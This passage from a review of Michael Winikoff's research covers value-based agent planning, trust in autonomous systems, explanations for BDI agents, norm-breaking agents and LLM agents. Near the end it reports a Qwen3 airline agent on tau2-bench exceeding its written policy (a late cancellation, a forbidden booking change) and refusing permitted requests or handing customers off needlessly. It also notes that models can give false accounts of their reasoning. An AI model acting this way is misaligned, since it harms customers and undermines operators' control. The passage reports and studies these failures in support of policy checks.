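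Their example is a care robot that arranges a meal for an elderly person. It can serve toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from either a local shop or a cheaper, less sustainable multinational (the "evil" pizza company). The programmer labels the plans with their effects on four values, which add up as follows:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
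| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Multinational's pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

Two of the figures for local pizza are averages, because the user will walk to the shop in good weather and drive in bad.

Each value has a target and a current level, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. It also has a salience, meaning how much it matters to the goal at hand. The importance of a value v is

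salience(v) × (target(v) − level(v))²

or zero if the level has already reached the target. The agent looks for the combination of plans that will leave the smallest total importance across all the values. Squaring the gap gives priority to values that have fallen far behind. A person who has eaten badly all week may therefore get a different meal from someone with the same priorities who has eaten well.

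Choices also constrain one another, since an agent that decides on toast can't then collect a pizza. Cranefield and colleagues therefore convert the whole tree into equations and constraints for a standard solver, which took about a quarter of a second on this example.

In their first test, all the targets are 100, all four values are equally salient, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. They report that local pizza is the best choice, but the published formula and figures give a different answer. Desire is already above its target, so the extra appeal of pizza does not improve its score, and the frozen meal is better on the other three values. The frozen meal leaves gaps of 40, 27 and 65, whose squares add up to 6,554. Local pizza leaves gaps of 53, 40 and 71.5, for a total of about 9,521. Presumably either the starting levels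 or the formula as printed contains a mistake.

Two other results do fit the figures. The frozen meal wins when all four values are equally important, and toast wins when saving money overrides everything else. The slip shows how hard it is for a reader to check choices that depend on so many invented numbers, such as the 20 points of desire assigned to a pizza, but it doesn't undermine the method. Cranefield and colleagues left open how well the approach would work on larger problems and how to turn values into explanations. Winikoff later pursued the second question under the name of valuings.

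### What trust requires

According to a University of Otago profile from Winikoff's time as head of department, trust in autonomous systems depends on users understanding how a system reaches its decisions and having guarantees about what it will do. For example, a nursing robot that finds an incapacitated person should always call for medical help at once, whatever else it is doing.

In 2017 Winikoff developed this into a paper for the fifth EMAS workshop. He asked when people will *appropriately* trust an autonomous system, meaning that they come to trust systems that deserve it and distrust those that don't. He proposed three prerequisites:

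- "a social framework that provides recourse" when a system's decision has bad consequences for someone
- "the system's ability to provide explanations of its behaviour", that is, why it made a particular decision
- "verification & validation of the system", to provide assurance that it has certain key properties in all situations

He considered all three necessary, but did not claim that they were sufficient.

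The prerequisites support each other. Even a carefully built system will sometimes fail, but recourse makes it reasonable to trust it anyway. Recourse could be a court case or an insurance scheme like New Zealand's, which covers everyone in the country for accidental injury. Anyone seeking compensation has to establish what went wrong, and the system's explanation can be part of the evidence. The case for verification rests on Winikoff's work with Cranefield, because developers need mathematical methods if testing can't cover enough of an agent's behaviour.

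Those methods can only check the properties that someone thinks to specify. Winikoff suggested starting from general principles such as "cause no harm" and working out how a particular design might violate them. A care robot could do harm by giving the wrong medicine, failing to give a reminder, or failing to call for help in a fire. The properties to verify are then that the robot does none of these things. He returned to the problem in a 2019 paper, *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*. In 2018, he also worked with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher on "slicing", which removes the parts of a program that cannot affect the property being checked, leaving less to verify.

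The paper also discusses a fourth element, reasoning about human values, which Winikoff thought desirable but not essential. If a person with dementia wants to go for a walk, for example, the robot has to weigh their autonomy and health against the risk that they will get lost, and it might arrange for somebody to go with them. His article for The Conversation that year, *How to make robots that we can trust*, gives a different list: explanations, recourse and human values. It mentions verification only as something others have argued for. The paper sets out the argument more carefully and is the better guide to his position.

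As evidence that explanations matter, Winikoff cited a 1981 study in which physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a computer adviser and did not insist on perfect accuracy. The physicians, however, would still have made the final decision themselves. In The Conversation, he wrote that the experiments needed to identify the prerequisites "have not yet been performed", and called his list "educated guesses".

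Experiments on people's willingness to trust would also settle only part of the question. People do rely on software that nobody has verified and that can't explain itself. Winikoff answered that trusting such a system with one's life is excessive, but that is a judgement about when people *should* trust a system. To test it, researchers would have to compare people's trust with the system's actual reliability. He also excluded systems that learn and change over time, since checks made during design may not remain valid.

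### Superintelligence

The trust paper set aside hypothetical superintelligent machines. That October, after the *Otago Daily Times* republished an article warning about them, Winikoff (2017) argued in an opinion piece that this was not the time to sound the alarm.

Winikoff first questioned the expertise of the prominent people giving warnings about AI. Max Tegmark, whom the newspaper had called an AI expert, is a physicist, and many of the others were entrepreneurs or philosophers. Researchers who worked on AI knew that general intelligence was extremely hard to achieve, and that doing one task well was a long way from doing every task well. Winikoff cited a survey in which machine learning researchers estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI within 45 years. They thought explosive progress after that point was possible but improbable.

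Winikoff acknowledged that experts are not always right. The appeal to expertise was still weaker than it looked, because some leading AI researchers were also worried. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had been warning about superintelligence for several years. An outcome this serious also remains a concern even if it is "possible but improbable".

He also argued that intelligence may have a limit, because the speed of light restricts computation and some problems have no efficient solution. He compared this to a skydiver, who stops accelerating on reaching terminal velocity. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence must grow without end, but a limit is only reassuring if it is close to the human level. The limits on computation also apply to human brains, but their existence doesn't show that brains are anywhere near them.

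Winikoff also distinguished risks known to be possible, such as an asteroid strike, from speculative ones, and said we could equally well worry about cats developing telepathy. But by this test every new technology counts as speculative until somebody builds it. In early 1945 no one had exploded an atomic bomb, but there were good reasons to think it possible. Human-level AI also differed from telepathy in cats because many people were trying to build it.

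His last point was that alarm about superintelligence distracts from the problems automation already causes. This is a reasonable complaint about newspaper coverage but a less persuasive argument against research, since methods for verifying what an autonomous system will do should help with both kinds of problem.

The gap between specialised and general AI has closed much faster than Winikoff expected. The 45-year forecast from the 2016 survey pointed to about 2061, but in the 2023 survey from the same series, researchers put the 50% point at 2047. Winikoff had described a general AI as one that could play chess, recognise faces, hold a conversation and learn as effectively as a person. By late 2026 a single model can converse, interpret images, complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.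 This still falls short of the surveys' definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

### "Stupid machines" and autonomous weapons

Winikoff restated his case in *AI myths & misperceptions*, a set of slides for a general audience made at Wellington in 2020 or later. He adds that intelligence is not a single quantity. He also argues that a machine of human ability would not necessarily be able to improve itself quickly, since decades of work by very clever people had not brought human-level AI close. The first point doesn't refute the definition of superintelligence he quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which only requires greatly exceeding humans in virtually all domains. On the second point, a human-level program might still improve itself quickly because, unlike human researchers, it could be copied thousands of times and run day and night.

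The slides are more convincing about the harm that limited systems can do. Winikoff said we should worry about stupid machines, not intelligent ones, and about people misusing them. In one of his examples, Google Translate translated Hungarian sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun, using "he" for the clever person, the politician and the professor, and "she" for the beautiful person, the cleaner and the assistant. The software had picked up these associations from its data. He was less certain about unemployment, and thought AI would probably take over parts of jobs rather than whole ones.

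Autonomous weapons worried him for the same reason. They require only cheap, "dumb" robots pursuing goals that people have set, not human-level AI, and he thought they were probably feasible already. In his 2017 paper on trust, he had written that there was a strong case for banning their development. On 25 July 2019, just after his move to Wellington, he argued for a ban in *An area in which we can take moral leadership*, an article for the New Zealand outlet Newsroom that he wrote with Cranefield and the Otago computer scientist Alistair Knott.

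## Victoria University of Wellington: explanation, language models and leadership

Winikoff has worked in Wellington since June 2019 and was head of school for four of those years. Victoria University of Wellington still listed him as a professor in November 2026.

In April 2026 Winikoff described himself as past president of IFAAMAS, the non-profit foundation that oversees the AAMAS conference. Anyone who has attended two of the last four conferences is a member. The members elect a board of 27 volunteers, who choose the venues and chairs and underwrite the contracts. Winikoff was also co-editor-in-chief of the field's main journal, JAAMAS, which is independent of the foundation, and sat on the steering committee of the EMAS workshops. Outside the agents community, he chaired the committee that manages the ICORE rankings of computing conferences.

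Much of his research at Wellington has been about explanation, which he had named in 2017 as one of the prerequisites for appropriate trust.

### Asking a program "why?"

This work began at Otago with a tool for programmers. When an agent does something odd, the cause may lie many steps back, and a programmer with an ordinary debugger has to search for it. Amy Ko and Brad Myers had built the Whyline, which let programmers pick a step and ask why it had happened. It cut debugging time by a factor of eight for users of the teaching language Alice. In 2012, Koen Hindriks suggested doing the same for agents. In *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, Winikoff (2017) wrote formal definitions for AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI language, and built a prototype.

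His principle is that an earlier point explains a step if the program could have gone another way there and would then not have reached that step. There may be many such points, so the system reports the nearest and lets the programmer ask "why?" again.

In his example, an agent has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block, in that order. While carrying a blue block, b3, it walks to another blue block, b2, and fails to pick it up because it can hold only one. The programmer asks why it tried. The system answers that the plan for fetching a block was applicable because the next colour was blue, b2 was blue, and the agent was not holding b2. Further questions reveal that "not holding b2" has been true since the program started. This helps the programmer find the mistake, which is that the context condition should have checked that the agent was holding no block.

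The agent still took the blue block, b3, to the right place because it tried another plan when the pick-up failed. A test that looked only at the final result would have missed the bug, so the failure handling that makes BDI agents robust can also hide their faults. That is a good reason to want such a tool. However, the prototype handled only one agent at a time, and Winikoff had not yet tested it with programmers.

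### Explaining a cup of coffee

Step numbers and context conditions are no use to the owner of a household robot, so Winikoff worked on explanations that anyone could follow. He did this with Galina Sidorenko, who was also at Otago for part of the project, and with Virginia and Frank Dignum. They started from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own behaviour. Malle found that people's reasons include desires, beliefs and valuings, which express a liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. BDI agents already had goals and beliefs, so their 2021 paper *Why Bad Coffee?* added valuings, building on the earlier work on choosing plans by values.

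They imagine an academic who wants coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen has free but bad coffee, and the machine needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has good free coffee in her office, if she is in. A shop sells very good coffee.

To explain an action, the software goes through the agent's goal-plan tree and the record of what it did. It collects the goals that the action served, the conditions that made the action possible, and the conditions that ruled out other options. If another option was available, it adds that the agent preferred the one it took. It also includes failed attempts as reasons. If the visitor finds that Ann has left and goes to the shop, part of the explanation is that he tried to get coffee from her office and couldn't.

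Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses a case in which the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. It had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. The question "why did you get your own card?" produces six reasons:

| Reason | Type | Still included if the question adds "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
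| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | desire | no |
| It had its own card | belief | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | no |
| Ann was not in her office | belief | no |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | valuing | yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | valuing | no |

People who ask such a question rarely want all six. They usually have an alternative in mind, called the foil, which Winikoff uses as a filter. If the foil is borrowing a card, that would also have led to kitchen coffee, so the choice of the kitchen can't explain why the agent used its own card. The filter therefore removes the desire for kitchen coffee, the general availability of a card, Ann's absence and the comparison with the shop.

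How much this shortens an explanation depends on the foil. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, Winikoff's published rules would keep all six reasons, because the two options separate at the top of the tree. They would keep even Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. If the questioner names no foil, the software includes every reason relevant to at least one possible foil.

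Contrastive explanations are still often shorter than full ones. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same. Other researchers are also working on contrastive explanations, including Davies and Esfandiari, whose *Ex-Plan* produces them for AgentSpeak programs from a record of the program's execution.

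### Do the explanations help?

The early studies measured which explanations people liked. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee-seeker's choice. They generally preferred the one that combined valuings with beliefs and the one that compared the options in concrete terms, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop".

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) describes a phone assistant called SAM that surprises its owner by buying a bus ticket home. People again preferred an explanation made of beliefs and valuings. Including a valuing multiplied the odds of a better ranking by about 11, compared with 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. An explanation was less popular if it included a statement such as "I needed to buy a ticket so that you could take the bus", but only one of the five did, and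 it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length instead.

They also found a moderate correlation (0.46) between trust in SAM and trust in technology generally. They took this as encouraging, because if general attitudes had determined people's trust in SAM, explanations could have done little to change it.

People may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them, so in the 2026 study Winikoff measured trust as well as preference. He received 161 responses from people recruited online and excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. He had randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 in each group. Everyone read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. In one, the robot mixes the batter by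 hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive explanation gave only the last of these reasons.

These were the median trust scores, out of five:

| System | Contrastive explanation | Full explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.17 | 3.5 |

(In another passage the two medians for full explanations appear the other way round, presumably by mistake. The ranking of the three groups is the same either way.)

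People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, though the result for the drone was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042). Neither kind did significantly better than no explanation. Compared with no explanation, full explanations seem to have made people less confident that the system had acted correctly in two situations, when the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and when the drone set off to recharge. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations reduce confidence.

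Oddly, those were also the two situations in which people said they preferred the full explanation. They preferred the contrastive one when the robot collected ingredients and when it mixed by hand, and had no clear preference in the other two. For the spatula, Winikoff suggests that the foil was wrong. The contrastive answer explained why the robot had not tossed the pancake, and so left out that the first side was done, which anyone wondering why the robot was flipping the pancake at all would have needed to know.

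The wording may also have affected the drone's scores. In two of its three situations the drone is delivering supplies, yet the full explanation gives its task as guiding the first responder. The contrastive versions omit this task description. A reader who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less, regardless of the explanation's length.

Winikoff acknowledges that he used only two simple systems, but a more serious limit is that both behaved sensibly throughout. Since 2017 he has aimed for *appropriate* trust, so a good explanation should also make people trust a badly behaved system less. This study could not show whether it does. For the same reason, the lack of any gain over giving no explanation doesn't refute his claim that explanations are necessary, though it counts against adding them in the hope that people will automatically trust a system more. Winikoff advises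 letting users name the foil and testing explanations on representative users before relying on them.

### Setting a standard for explanations

Buyers and regulators also need a way to specify what a system should be able to explain. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez argue that existing standards are too vague for this. The European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI has only two questions about explanation. IEEE P7001, a transparency standard, has a scale for end users from 0 to 5. Level 0 requires nothing, level 3 requires answers to "why?" questions, level 4 requires answers to "what if?" questions, and level 5 requires continuous explanations adapted to the user. The standard covers matters that the scoresheet leaves out, such as warning bystanders about sensors, but is less detailed on explanation.

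Their scoresheet records whether the code, training data and developers are accessible, and whether users can find out how the system works and how well. It also lists the questions the system can answer about particular decisions, the concepts it uses in its answers, and how far those answers are automated. It gives no overall score, but someone choosing between two systems can see which one lacks a feature they need.

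It also covers whether the explanations are reliable, and why. Software can give a plausible explanation unrelated to its real reasons, which may be worse than giving none. The risk is low if the explanation comes directly from the part of the system that made the decision, or from a log of what it did, as in the coffee example. If it comes from a separate model, Winikoff and colleagues suggest changing the supposed reason and checking whether the system's behaviour changes too.

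Sebastian Rodriguez of RMIT has been one of Winikoff's most regular collaborators in recent years, often together with John Thangarajah. In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield suggested that society might certify agents in a similar way to pilots. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, a 2021 JAAMAS article Winikoff wrote with Michael Fisher and four others, is about what regulators, engineers and researchers would need to do to make certification possible.

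### Rules an agent can break

People sometimes break rules deliberately, and an agent that works among them may need to weigh a rule against its other aims. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026), by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, gives a method for programming agents to do this. Its example is the rule that train passengers must have a ticket or face a fine.

The developer turns the rule into a small goal-plan tree with three plans: buy a ticket, travel without one, or do nothing because the rule doesn't apply. The developer then links this tree to the agent's plan for taking the train and labels each option with its consequences. Because the agent considers those consequences when it chooses how to travel, the rule can affect whether it takes the train.

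Suppose a ticket costs 1, driving costs 2, and travelling without a ticket costs 1.5 on average in fines. Because the agent cares about sustainability, the train counts as equal to driving for speed in this model, so the agent picks the cheapest option. If it approves of paying for public services, it halves the ticket's cost to 0.5 in its calculations and buys one. If it resents paying, it doubles the cost to 2 and takes the train without a ticket. If driving becomes cheaper than both the ticket and the expected fine, it drives.

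According to Winikoff and colleagues, earlier methods could not handle all three cases, and most required changes to the agent platform. Theirs runs on existing BDI platforms. It has trouble with rules that forbid a state of affairs, such as being on a train without a ticket, because ordinary BDI agents don't look ahead to the results of their actions. The developer can often forbid an action instead, in this case boarding without a ticket. The method has also had only a small demonstration. Developers would still have to decide which rules an agent may break, since a nursing robot, for example, shouldn't weigh the drawbacks of calling for help against the penalty for failing to call.

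### Language models as agents

In his November 2025 talk, Winikoff described LLM-based agents as "highly hyped" and "not a great idea". He complained that LLMs are opaque, make things up, and reason and plan badly. He also objected to their energy use and what he called "IP theft". His evidence on planning was a September 2024 study of OpenAI's o1, which was already old for the field. He was more positive about using LLMs to help write agent software, as long as a person breaks down the problem, specifies the requirements and tests, and reviews the code.

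In *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (2026), Winikoff gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a list of priorities for a rescue drone and asked what it should do in six situations. GPT-5.2 got all six right and Claude got five. Claude wrongly had the drone stay with an injured civilian when the instructions put checking on a newly detected one first. Claude later summarised the priorities correctly, contradicting its own decision. Both models made more mistakes when he put the priorities in an unnatural order, but he judged that they had done well overall.

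He then turned to a harder test, the airline section of a benchmark called τ²-bench. An LLM acts as a customer service agent while another LLM plays the customer. The agent can look up and change bookings, but must follow a written policy. Winikoff examined 50 runs by a Qwen3 model, of which the benchmark marked 7 as failures:

- In three, the model misapplied the policy. It cancelled a booking after the 24-hour limit because it compared only the dates and not the times, changed a basic economy booking that the policy did not allow it to change, and refused a cancellation that the policy permitted.
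- In two, it handed the customer over to a human unnecessarily.
- In one, it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two.
- In one, it refused compensation, which Winikoff thought was correct under the policy.

He concludes that simple symbolic checks, meaning explicit rules in ordinary code, could easily have prevented the policy errors. This is clearly right for two of the three, because code that runs whenever the model tries to change a booking could have blocked both the late cancellation and the basic economy change. The wrongly refused cancellation is harder to prevent, since the model never tried to cancel and the check would not have run. The model would have had to check the request against a separate policy module before refusing it.

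The sample is also small, and Winikoff left another 150 runs for later. If the model's overall score of 71% covers all 200 runs, he had looked at only 7 of about 58 failures.

### When to add symbolic checks

Winikoff proposes that developers ask four questions:

1. Is an LLM suitable for the problem at all? He thinks not if lives depend on the system, or if it has to account for its decisions.
2. Should the LLM run in the finished system, or only write the code for it? Developers can inspect and test code, and it is cheaper to run.
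3. Where could symbolic reasoning make up for the LLM's weaknesses?
4. Which part should be in charge? The LLM can call symbolic modules as tools, a symbolic program can call the LLM, or the two can call each other.

For the airline, he would let the LLM run the conversation, since customers write in ordinary language, and check the policy whenever it is about to act.

His claim that LLMs alone perform inadequately depends on their error rates, so it may not last. The best airline score he cites is 73%, for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but he also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98% in the benchmark's telecom section. Those scores date from early 2026 at the latest, and developers have released much stronger models since. If the benchmark marks some correct decisions as failures, as Winikoff suspects, the scores also understate the models' performance.

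The case for a policy check depends much less on error rates. Comparing two times takes a few lines of code, so it is worth doing even if the model rarely gets it wrong. The check also helps when customers lie. In the late cancellation test, the customer falsely claimed that the airline had already approved the request. A model that handles honest customers almost perfectly might still accept a persuasive lie, but the lie would not affect a comparison of two times.

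His objections about explanations and guarantees would still apply even if a model scored perfectly. A model can make the right decision and give a false account of why, which is the reliability problem recorded in the scoresheet. A long run of correct answers also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be correct. Symbolic software doesn't automatically provide a guarantee either, as Winikoff's own work on testing BDI agents showed. Developers can verify a short policy check fairly easily, but a large BDI agent controlling the whole system would again have too many possible behaviours to test.
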